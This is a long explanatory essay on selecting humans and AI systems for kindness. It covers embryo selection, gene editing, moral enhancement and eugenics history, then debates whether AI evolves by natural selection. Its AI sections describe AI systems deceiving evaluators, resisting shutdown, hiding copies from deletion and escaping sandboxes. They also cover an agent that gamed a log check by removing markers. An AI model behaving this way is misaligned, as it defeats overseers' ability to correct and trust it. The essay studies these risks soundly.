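Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and can choose which to implant. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much selecting embryos for intelligence could raise a child's IQ. Choosing the best of ten would add about 11.5 points, and the best of 100 about 19. They also considered a more radical technique that would turn embryonic stem cells into eggs and sperm, so that a laboratory could breed several generations without anyone being born. Five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might add as much as 65 points. All these estimates were for a future in which geneticists know nearly all the genetic variants that affect intelligence.

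Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) calculated that selecting embryos using the genetic scores available at the time would raise IQ by about 2.5 points. They also studied 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five.

Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from how much the scores can predict. Embryos from the same parents differ only by about half of the genetic variation in the population, so the expected gain, in standard deviations, is

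gain = k × √(r²/2)

where r² is the share of variation that the score predicts, and k is how far the best of a batch usually lies above its average (1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten).

| Variation the score predicts | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, close to what Shulman and Bostrom assumed for IQ | 0.58 (8.7 IQ points) | 0.77 (11.5 IQ points) |
| 5%, roughly what scores for IQ predicted in 2019 | 0.18 (2.8 IQ points) | 0.24 (3.6 IQ points) |
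| 1%, a guess for altruism | 0.08 | 0.11 |

A gain of 0.11 would move an average child from the 50th percentile of altruism to the 54th. The formula also slightly overestimates the gain, because it assumes that the best embryo leads to a birth, and many embryos don't.

Companies now sell embryo selection, mostly for health, height and intelligence. Nucleus Genomics offers predictions of all three, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that its rival Herasight screens for height, longevity and IQ. City News Service's *Super babies?* adds that some firms claim to estimate personality, and that a full cycle costs between $50,000 and $200,000.

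Reading an embryo's genome is getting cheaper. In April 2026, GenEmbryomics and Genomic Prediction (2026) announced a test that costs less than $500 per embryo. American regulators had not cleared the test, and its polygenic scores were still in development.

Marketing claims about embryo selection can be hard to interpret. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports a projected difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, choosing the highest instead of picking at random would gain about half that, even if the model is accurate. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* warns that many polygenic scores partly reflect where people live and how rich they are, and that they work poorly for people whose ancestors weren't European. *What Genetic Testing Can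 (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that professional bodies have called the companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists disagree among themselves.

### Editing genes that children inherit

Selection is limited to the combinations of genes that two parents happen to produce. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the child and its descendants inherit the change. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called *CCR5*, imitating a natural variant that protects people from HIV. His edits didn't reproduce that variant exactly. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

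A 2020 review of national policies found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly allowed it for general use. Since 2015, Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering trials. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium. But a start-up called Preventive, whose backers include Sam Altman, raised $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

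Gene editing is best suited to diseases caused by a single gene. Editing for altruism would be much harder, because altruism probably depends on thousands of variants whose effects nobody has measured accurately. Many genes also affect more than one trait. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) gives the example of mice whose extra copies of a gene that improves learning also made them more sensitive to pain.

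A useful trait can also become harmful when conditions change. Akbari and colleagues found that one variant of a gene called *TYK2* rose from almost nothing to about 9% of the population between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. People with two copies are very vulnerable to tuberculosis, so a decision to spread the variant could have seemed wise for thousands of years before it proved disastrous. Greater trust in strangers might carry a similar risk, since it is useful in an honest society but would become dangerous if swindling were common.

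### Would it be right to make people more moral?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that humanity needs to try anyway. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they point out that human morality evolved in small groups with simple weapons, so people care most about those near them and find it hard to care about strangers or the distant future. That mattered less when nobody could kill more than a few people at once. But small groups may soon be able to make weapons that kill millions, and billions of people together can damage the climate. Persson and Savulescu think moral education has worked too slowly, so researchers should also look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In an earlier paper, they suggested that safe moral enhancement, if it is ever developed, should be compulsory, like schooling.

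Pearce makes a similar argument for rewriting human nature. He thinks keeping our genes as they are in an age of weapons of mass destruction is a huge risk, greater than runaway AI.

A weakness of this argument is that a small increase in average kindness would still leave many dangerous people. Suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would kill everyone if they could. Stopping half of humanity from having children for a generation would make people kinder by 0.32 standard deviations. If malice follows a bell curve, about 1,600 of these dangerous people would remain. Controlling the weapons might reduce the danger more. Shifting the average would help more with problems such as climate change, which depend on the combined behaviour of ordinary people.

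The philosopher John Harris objects that moral enhancement would threaten freedom. Borrowing from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, he argues that there is no virtue in doing what we must, so people need the "freedom to fall". He would rather improve people's reasoning and knowledge. He also doubts that anyone could remove bad impulses without removing good ones, because the hostility behind prejudice also makes people angry at cruelty.

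Persson and Savulescu reply that naturally kind people are no less free than others. Somebody who would never consider torturing a child hasn't lost an important liberty, and it makes little difference whether her kindness came from her parents' genes or from a laboratory. This seems right for treatments that strengthen sympathy and leave people to act on their own reasons, but it doesn't work for treatments that prevent wrongdoing directly. Savulescu and Persson imagined a "God Machine" that would monitor everyone's thoughts and change their minds just before they committed a serious crime. They accepted that it would take away some freedom, but thought that preventing murders could justify this loss.

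Some experimental evidence supports Harris's doubt about precision. In 2010, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found that men who had inhaled oxytocin became more trusting and generous towards their own group, but also more willing to act against a rival group that threatened it. Stronger group loyalty of this kind is the opposite of what Persson and Savulescu want. The evidence is modest, however, because later researchers have questioned many oxytocin findings.

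In *Breaking Evolution's Chains* (2011), Powell and Buchanan criticise the idea that evolution is a master engineer whose work we would only spoil. Evolution already changes human genes without anyone's consent. It does little to prevent suffering after the reproductive years, and a useful mutation can spread only if people without it leave fewer descendants. Deliberate change could spread a benefit without those losses, and could produce combinations of genes that natural selection can't reach one small step at a time. They conclude that we should compare the risks of deliberate change with the risks of not intervening.

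This is a good answer to anyone who trusts nature, but it doesn't show that genes are the best thing to change. In their later work on moral progress, Powell and Buchanan argue that people become more tolerant when they feel safe and more hostile to outsiders when they feel threatened. If so, better institutions could make people kinder without changing any genes. The abolition of slavery took a few generations, far too few for selection to have been the main cause.

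### Who has chosen before

People have already tried to direct human evolution through eugenics, a term Darwin's cousin Francis Galton coined in 1883. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the 20th century, and Sweden about 63,000. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and then murdered at least 200,000 disabled people. Many early supporters in Britain and America were scientists and social reformers who believed they were helping future generations.

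Eugenicists were bad at judging people. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman the state had labelled feeble-minded. The state had given her mother and baby daughter the same label. Historians have since found no good evidence that Buck was feeble-minded, and her daughter later made her school's honour roll. T. H. Huxley had foreseen this problem in 1894, doubting that even the best judge of character could pick out which of a hundred children would become useful adults. He also objected that eugenics would require humans to select among themselves, as if pigeons had to do the work of a pigeon breeder.

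Sterilisation was also a poor way to change the population. Suppose a disease affects only people who inherit a faulty gene from both parents, and one person in 10,000 has it. About 2% of people then carry a single copy without being ill. Even if a government sterilised every patient in every generation, halving the gene's frequency would take 100 generations, or nearly 3,000 years.

The geneticist H. J. Muller rejected racial and class eugenics but wanted a voluntary programme that selected for cooperation as well as intelligence. In *Out of the Night* (1935), he proposed that women could choose to conceive with the sperm of outstanding men. His examples included Lenin and Marx, but he left both out of later lists. If the programme had begun in 1935, thousands of children might have carried the genes of men he soon stopped recommending.

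After Muller's death, the businessman Robert Graham opened a sperm bank based on the idea and at first named it after Muller. But Graham recruited Nobel-winning scientists as donors, so in practice he selected for intelligence much more than kindness.

The biologist Julian Huxley, T. H. Huxley's grandson, supported Muller's scheme and popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. He was sincerely concerned for humanity's future and hoped that people would take conscious charge of their own evolution. Yet he shared the prejudices of his class. In the 1930s he had suggested that long unemployment could be a reason for sterilisation, which treats an economic problem as a genetic defect.

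Today parents usually do the choosing, and a couple who pick an embryo aren't stopping anyone else from having children, as the old eugenics programmes did at their worst. But parents may want different things for their child than the world needs. Most of the benefit of intelligence goes to the child who has it, while the benefit of kindness goes largely to other people. Parents might therefore prefer everyone's children to be kinder and still choose intelligence for their own, so that theirs don't fall behind. Companies don't offer to select embryos for kindness, which is consistent with this, though they may also leave it out because nobody can predict it.

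Parents' choices would change the population very slowly. About one in 40 American babies is born through IVF. If all IVF parents chose the embryo with the highest altruism score out of ten, and the score predicted 1% of the variation in altruism, the next generation's average altruism would rise by about 0.003 standard deviations. Pearce, who is far more optimistic about genetic enhancement, still expects germline changes to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years.

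## Are AI systems evolving by natural selection, or being bred?

Developers can replace an AI system within months, so an artificial successor could arrive long before people had changed much. Whether anyone chose its character would depend on how AI systems come to be copied or abandoned. Some researchers think this process is already becoming natural selection. Others think developers breed AI systems much as farmers breed cattle, and can breed them to be docile.

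### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known case for natural selection comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It has four steps:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. They differ from each other, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones into later systems.
2. Companies and armed forces do the selecting, under competition that leaves them little choice about what to select.
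3. Selfish agents tend to win this competition.
4. The usual causes of altruism don't extend to humans.

He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they will have no motivation to cooperate with humans.

To illustrate the second step, he imagines companies that at first check everything their AI systems produce. After months without a correction, they stop checking to save money. Then they give the systems vaguer tasks, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A company that refuses falls behind its rivals. AI systems can take control this way without anyone wanting them to, as long as each company prefers a little less oversight to losing customers.

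The third step depends on the rules an agent follows. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. If it makes more money, other companies will copy it. For similar reasons, Hendrycks expects competition to favour deception, power-seeking and resistance to being switched off. One careful developer couldn't prevent this, because other developers' less altruistic agents would outcompete its own. It could also happen quickly, since millions or billions of AI generations might pass within a human lifetime.

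In the fourth step, Hendrycks rules out kinship as a reason for machines to help us, and reciprocity too once we have nothing to trade. He also argues that group selection and moral reasoning might not make them help us either. Groups of AI systems could, for instance, prosper by helping each other and ignoring us.

The economist Tyler Cowen complained that the argument lacked a model. A model would have to specify how much a company gains from an unscrupulous agent, how often it gets caught, and how reliably one system's traits pass to the next. If fines are large and detection is likely, a law-abiding agent could be more profitable. Hendrycks thinks we can predict the broad outcome without such details, as people once predicted eclipses without fully understanding gravity. But those people had long records of past eclipses, and nobody has a record of AI populations evolving in the real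 world. Researchers have since started building mathematical models of the process.

### Degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too easy to meet. A herd of dairy cows meets them, but nobody expects cows to take over. They think we should judge a process by how closely it resembles typical natural selection.

One way to judge whether AI systems are evolving by natural selection is to place them in what Godfrey-Smith calls a Darwinian space, where each evolving population has a position along several dimensions. These include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and whether individuals succeed because of their own features or by accident. Wild animals are typical cases of natural selection. Empires are marginal cases because they grow and shrink without having clear offspring. Most computer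 viruses are also marginal because they copy themselves but don't vary.

AI development seems to be a marginal case of natural selection in several ways. Living things vary partly because of copying errors, most of them small. Digital copies can be exact, so if a company installs a model on 10,000 servers, selection has no differences to act on. New variants appear when engineers make them, sometimes by redesigning a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't say whether he expects variation to come from errors or from designers.

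Developers also copy each other. A company can adopt a training method that a rival invented last month, whereas a rabbit inherits its genes from two parents. This copying lets a useful trait spread across lineages without any lineage outgrowing the others.

Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. Mutations occur regardless of whether they are useful, whereas engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it.

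These are good reasons to doubt that biology can predict how AI will develop, but they don't show that AI will be safe. Bacteria can gain antibiotic resistance by taking genes from unrelated bacteria, which is much faster than waiting for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a suggestion that a language model could do something similar by working out which abilities it needs to survive and finding code for them. Sharing code and planning ahead would make AI's evolution less Darwinian but also faster.

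### Domesticated or feral

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. Breeders decide which animals reproduce, so the animals develop traits the breeders want, as Belyaev's foxes became tame. A gene that makes dogs docile is "selfish" in Richard Dawkins's sense, because it spreads at the expense of other versions of the gene, but the dogs are gentle. Ruthless competition between AI systems could likewise produce gentle systems.

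Human Progress applies this to existing systems. People decided to build and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it on its own after competing with other models in the wild. Customers mostly want friendly and accurate systems, and a company whose chatbot encourages suicide will hurry to fix it. Boudry and Friederich also compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy. Airlines compete fiercely, but passengers and regulators punish crashes, so the market hasn't favoured planes that crash.

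However, domestication works best for traits that the people doing the selecting can observe and want. Everyone can see a plane crash, but customers can't punish a deception they never discover, and they may not care about harm to someone else.

Boudry and Friederich accept that Hendrycks could be right about AI systems that "go feral". If superintelligent systems reproduced without human supervision, they would compete in a truly Darwinian way and could gravely endanger human societies. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and who controls reproduction.

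### A market of twenty agents

Control over reproduction may not be enough if the people in control choose a poor rule. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested two rules on populations of 20 AI agents. The agents all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, the agents had to multiply and subtract five-digit numbers.

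Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500, so an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, there were no fines, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they produced. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents by having the language model rewrite the prompts of agents chosen at random from the five most profitable survivors. They also ran a version without money, in which they removed and copied agents at random.

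| Rule | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per agent, first round | Tokens per agent, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

These are averages over ten runs, and the changes under random removal could be due to chance. In the second market, accuracy collapsed although nothing rewarded wrong answers. Working through a calculation takes tokens, so agents that skipped the working stayed solvent longer. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

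None of the agents knew the rules or received any feedback, so they couldn't have planned this. That supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can produce bad traits nobody intended. But the first market, which penalised errors, produced accurate agents, as the domestication argument predicts. The experiment also made selection unusually easy, because the researchers built the copying into it and the imaginary customers kept paying for wrong answers. The useless calculators resemble Hendrycks's selfish agents only in taking money for nothing, since they didn't seek power or resist removal.

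### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, published a warning in PNAS in April 2026. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. This resembles the distinction between domesticated and feral systems, but the three were much less confident that the breeders would stay in control.

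The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, summarised their reasons in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk or wool, which don't help an animal escape, but AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape their control. A system wouldn't need to be cleverer than humans to be dangerous. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain.

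Their other reason is that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI system are running, and ten of them can hide from a program that deletes 9,999 of every 10,000 ordinary copies. After one purge, about 100 ordinary copies and the ten hidden ones remain, so the share that can hide has risen from one in 100,000 to one in 11. If the population grows back to a million in the same proportions, a second purge leaves about 91 ordinary copies and 91,000 hidden ones. This happens only if the survivors can keep copying themselves and the copies inherit the ability to hide. Müller and colleagues concluded that people must keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

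Boudry replied in a commentary that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close a dangerous Darwinian process was. In a longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that existing digital ecosystems run in sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from the outside world. He also discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues saw as a step towards an ecosystem. The machine picks an AI agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests that version on benchmarks. Since people choose the benchmarks, this looks more like automated breeding than evolution in the wild.

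In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appealed to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argued that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, policy should start from the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. They also doubted that breeders could check their own work, because complex AI systems have to be judged by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can easily miss a rare catastrophic failure.

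Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered that caution can also do harm. Several countries, for example, suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine. But he accepts that a stricter rule might be reasonable for irreversible catastrophes, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides agree on at least one precaution and disagree mostly about how urgent the danger is.

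On testing, Boudry notes that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. This is less reassuring for AI, because a rare fault in a widely used system could be present in millions of copies at once, while a dog with a rare fault may bite somebody. An AI system could also behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested, which a puppy doesn't do.

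They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that AI systems able to deceive people gain leverage over them, which could help the systems start to replicate. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive. A moth's mimicry makes its genes more likely to survive, but a chatbot's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. That may be true of a single conversation, but during training developers adjust a model towards whatever scores well, so it will mislead graders more often if doing so raises its score. This is a form of selection even though the chatbot has no offspring. The lack of a selfish purpose also doesn't help the people who are misled, and Boudry agrees that the appearance of deception is worrying enough.

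Boudry adds that current systems have no goals beyond those people have programmed into them, and would sit idle forever if nobody asked them anything. A reader objected that AI agents now pursue goals over longer periods, and mentioned an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined this attack during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were doing a task that people had set, so Boudry could still be right that they had no drives of their own. But the attack shows that a sandbox may fail to contain AI systems, and that they can get past their limits without having evolved in the wild.

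### When does a system become a lineage?

Regulators who wanted to act on this debate would need to know when an AI system was close to evolving without human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter published in PNAS eight days after the July reply, proposed that they assess five things:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
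- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it can produce variants, for example by rewriting its own instructions
- whether something favours certain variants, such as profits, test scores or success in evading controls
- whether it can act on the outside world, for instance through a web browser or rented computers

A chatbot that forgets each conversation and can't alter itself would meet few of these criteria, however intelligent it was. The agents in Pilgrim's markets had heredity, variation and selection, but a program run by the researchers did all the copying, and the agents could only submit answers. If they had also been able to rent computers and install copies of themselves, they would have met all five criteria.

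Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models, much as dog breeders keep pedigrees. They would also set conditions for release. For instance, an agent shouldn't be able to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and developers should be able to revoke it and should test whether it accepts being shut down. Most of these conditions are pass-or-fail, but the letter gives no threshold for how much memory has to persist, or how strong selection has to be, before a system counts as evolvable. Regulators would still have to set those thresholds.

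### AI systems that help build AI systems

By the laboratories' own measures, AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

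OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It said people still set its research priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

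The results of an independent test were less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both of the agents' results. AI systems have also copied themselves in tests.

In late 2026, AI development still looks more like breeding than natural selection, because people decide which models to train and release. But people are delegating more and more of this work to AI systems. This exposes an ambiguity in the idea of domestication, which combines foresight with human control. An AI system that designed its own successor would have foresight, and Boudry and Friederich say that large designed changes make evolution less Darwinian whether humans or AI systems make them. But nobody would call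 the successor domesticated if humans had no say in its design. Humans could therefore lose control of what comes next without natural selection taking over.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models "agent-directed evolution", in which agents make variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. In the model, when learning is effective enough, agents adapt faster this way than by natural selection or by simply passing on what they have learned. But if they evaluate variants by the wrong standard, searching more widely leads them to the wrong result sooner.

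### Merging into one individual

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that humans and AI systems could instead become parts of a single evolving individual, with neither replacing the other.

Similar mergers have happened several times in the history of life. The ancestors of mitochondria, which supply energy to our cells, were free-living bacteria that came to live inside another microbe, and the two now reproduce as one. Biologists call such an event an evolutionary transition in individuality, because natural selection starts to act on the whole as well as on its parts. The transition is "egalitarian" when the partners are of different kinds, as here, and "fraternal" when they are of the same kind, like the cells that first stayed together to form animals.

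Natural selection can't act on a new kind of whole until such wholes vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Explaining these properties by selection among wholes would be circular, because that selection requires them. Rainey proposes that outside circumstances can supply them first.

Rainey thinks two things would be enough for humans and AI. A person and their AI device would have to keep learning from each other in ways that affected how many children the person had. And when people had children, they would have to copy the contents of their devices to their children's. Suppose a woman's AI assistant has spent 30 years learning to advise her about health, money and relationships, and her daughter receives a copy. If families with better assistants had more surviving children, both the families and their assistants would become more common. Rainey considers this possible very soon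 because it requires only a change in behaviour.

But natural selection would then move at the pace of human generations, while companies replace their AI models every few months. If a company updated everyone's assistant to the same version, most of the differences between families would vanish, and selection would have little to act on. For selection to work, families would have to keep what their assistants had learned separate for centuries. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) is more cautious about timing, describing the idea as speculative and arguing that selection could start to act on humans and AI together as they become more dependent on each other.

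A merger would remove one of Hendrycks's reasons for expecting AIs to be selfish. An assistant that could be copied only when its owner had children would gain from keeping her alive, just as mitochondria gain from keeping a cell alive. But an assistant that steered its owner into having six children and a miserable life would spread faster than one that helped her live happily with a single child.

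## If humans choose which AI systems are copied, does benevolence follow?

While people still decide which AI systems get copied, they could try to select for benevolence, much as Belyaev selected foxes for tameness. But Belyaev could see whether a fox was tame, and his foxes didn't design their offspring. Two mathematical models from 2026 explore what happens when people lack those advantages. In one, AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power to give them. In the other, people only partly control copying, so a lineage that helps humans has to gain at least as many copies from helping as it loses.

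### A tree of programs

In Harris's account, an AI program proposes its own successors, and nobody can dictate what it will propose. But people control the computers, so they decide which proposed programs to run and on how many machines. A program's fitness is the computing power that people allocate to its descendants. This is a version of the breeder scenario in which the animals design their offspring and the breeder chooses among them.

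Biologists often picture evolution as a population wandering over a landscape of possible genomes, where a later mutation can undo an earlier one. Harris replaces the landscape with an endlessly branching tree. Each program is a fork whose branches lead to its possible successors, and no path returns to an earlier program. One redesign can produce a program that barely resembles its parent.

### Why average fitness can fall

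Fisher's fundamental theorem, that average fitness can't fall without mutation, follows from the Price equation if the trait in question is fitness itself:

change in average fitness = variance of fitness / average fitness

Variance is never negative, so the change in average fitness can't be negative either. If half the population has a fitness of 1 and half has a fitness of 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1. After one generation, the fitter type makes up three quarters of the population, and the average has risen by 0.5, to 2.5.

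But if the programs with a fitness of 3 design successors with a fitness of only 2, the average falls to 1.75, even though people gave the better programs three times as much computing power. Small mutations keep such losses modest in most living things. A system that redesigns itself from scratch could lose or gain far more in a single step, so little about it follows from the theorem. In Harris's simplest counterexample, every program designs one successor that is worse than itself, so people can withhold computing power but have no better program to give it to.

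Long-run success in this model depends on how well a program's whole line of descendants does. Harris measures this with the "lineage exponent", the factor by which the line multiplies per generation in the long run:

lineage exponent = limit of (size of the lineage after *s* generations)^(1/*s*), as *s* grows

Suppose program A triples, its successors double, and all later generations merely replace themselves. Program B and its descendants always multiply by 1.5. A's line grows to six and stops there, while B's reaches 7.6 after five generations and keeps growing. A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 1.5, although A had twice B's fitness at the start. (For some erratic lineages the limit doesn't exist, and Harris uses upper and lower bounds instead.)

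A descendant's lineage exponent can easily be lower than its ancestor's, but it can't be higher, because the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and each program has one better and one worse successor. Fitness rises or falls by 1/2 at the first step, and the change halves at each step after that. A line that always takes the better step approaches a fitness of 2. A line that takes the worse step first can never exceed 1, even if every later step is better, and its share of the population shrinks towards zero. Early design decisions can therefore limit a lineage in ways that later selection can't repair.

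### Locking in the best design

Harris then gives a condition that would guarantee improvement, which he calls "η-locking". Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself. If there is also an upper limit to the fitness that programs can reach, average fitness rises to that limit, and nearly all running programs end up close to it.

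The locked copies keep gains in fitness from being lost. Suppose the best program so far has a fitness of 2, and 1% of its offspring are locked copies. The rest are new designs whose fitness is only 1.5 and stays there. The locked line is outnumbered 99 to one at first, but it grows by a third relative to the others each generation and overtakes them after 16. When a better design appears, it also leaves locked copies, which overtake the old ones.

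The guarantee is much weaker under a milder condition, where each program only has a probability η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. The long-run growth factor then stays above η times the best reachable fitness, which is 0.2 if η is 10% and the best fitness is 2. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking isn't enough, because a much fitter new program can produce so many successors that they far outnumber all the old locked copies, even though most of those successors are useless.

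Locking has a drawback for choosing successors. In the version with a fitness limit, locked copies eventually make up almost the entire population, so almost nothing in it can still change. If people had rewarded the wrong things, the mistake would last as long as they kept rewarding them.

In Harris's model, fitness is also an imperfect predictor of usefulness to humans. If the average usefulness of programs with a given fitness varies smoothly with fitness and has a lower bound, the population's average usefulness approaches the level typical of the fittest programs, which may be high or low. Even a high average would offer little reassurance if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

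### Selection for deception

In the result most relevant to benevolence, Harris models programs that can fool their evaluators. Each program has two features, capability and skill at deceiving the people who judge it. Each feature earns the program some computing power, and the program's fitness is the total computing power they earn. Harris assumes the two features vary independently. Given locking and a fitness limit, the population evolves towards the highest reachable level of both, because the total can't reach its maximum unless each part does.

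Even a small reward for deception is enough to make deceptive programs the majority. Suppose an honest program earns 10 units of computing power for its descendants, and an equally capable program that also flatters its evaluators earns 11. If they start in equal numbers, flatterers outnumber honest programs by almost 11 to one after 25 generations. This doesn't require the programs to plan anything, and it can happen even if the evaluators are doing their best.

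The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that capability and deception add together. If evaluators caught and deleted one flatterer in ten each generation, the flatterers would average 9.9 units instead of 11 and the honest programs would win, though the deletions would also favour flatterers that were harder to catch. Deception might also use up computing time that a program needs for real work, in which case the best combination could include very little deception.

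An experiment with language models suggests that deception can help bidders win when judges see only what they say. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents compete for imaginary contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, and the client, another language model, saw only the bidders' statements. Even without permission to deceive, the six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94% of single-round bids. The researchers then let each agent review a session and rewrite its own instructions. In the version that allowed deception, the success rate of Alibaba's Qwen model rose from 12% to 56%, and its bids contained more false claims.

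More lying didn't always help agents win. In six of seven pairings that argued over several rounds, agents won less often when the researchers had explicitly allowed deception than when they hadn't mentioned it. The evidence doesn't establish Ying and colleagues' claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, because the agents revised their instructions only once and nothing reproduced. The experiment shows agents learning to win over a gullible client, but it doesn't test Harris's model, which concerns populations over many generations.

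### Can benevolence be scored?

As a remedy, Harris tentatively suggests keeping human judgement out of the allocation of computing power. If programs received it based on their results on well-defined computing tasks, they would gain nothing by charming an evaluator. Similarly, Ying's client might have chosen better if it could have paid on delivery.

Harris accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the tasks, a problem known as reward hacking. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao describe an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system that rewrites its own agents. Its developers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, so they added markers to the logs to detect these claims. The test involved no human judge, and one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers.

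Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied a more general version of this problem. In his simulation, each AI model carries a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value to the world. Models with higher scores leave more copies. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well but does harm. When scores and true value are unrelated, 25% of beliefs are deceptive at the start, and selection raises this to about 35%. With a correlation of 0.8, which would be very good for a test of character, about 10% are deceptive at the start. The number that become permanent then varies from run to run, and only a perfect correlation eliminates deceptive beliefs.

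Eicher found that deception fell significantly when evaluators improved over time and kept changing their tests, and the population could still mutate. This raises a difficulty for Harris's remedy, because a population has time to adapt to a fixed, objective benchmark.

Objective tasks mostly measure capability, so kindness that doesn't raise the score won't spread, and it will become rarer if it takes computing time away from the task. Harris's remedy could therefore remove one pressure towards dishonesty without selecting for benevolence.

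We could try to score benevolence by its results, for example by giving more computing power to medical systems whose patients survive. But such a system could raise its score by turning away the sickest patients or, if the score were adjusted for how ill patients were, by exaggerating their illnesses. Survival is also among the easiest parts of welfare to measure. To find out whether someone feels respected or got the kind of help they wanted, we usually have to ask them, which brings back the human judgement that Harris wanted to remove.

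Objective criteria seem better at excluding some bad successors than at identifying good ones. Evaluators can check whether a system broke into a computer or ignored an order to shut down, provided that it can't alter the records, but they can't currently use a benchmark to determine whether it cares about anyone.

### Helping humans as insurance

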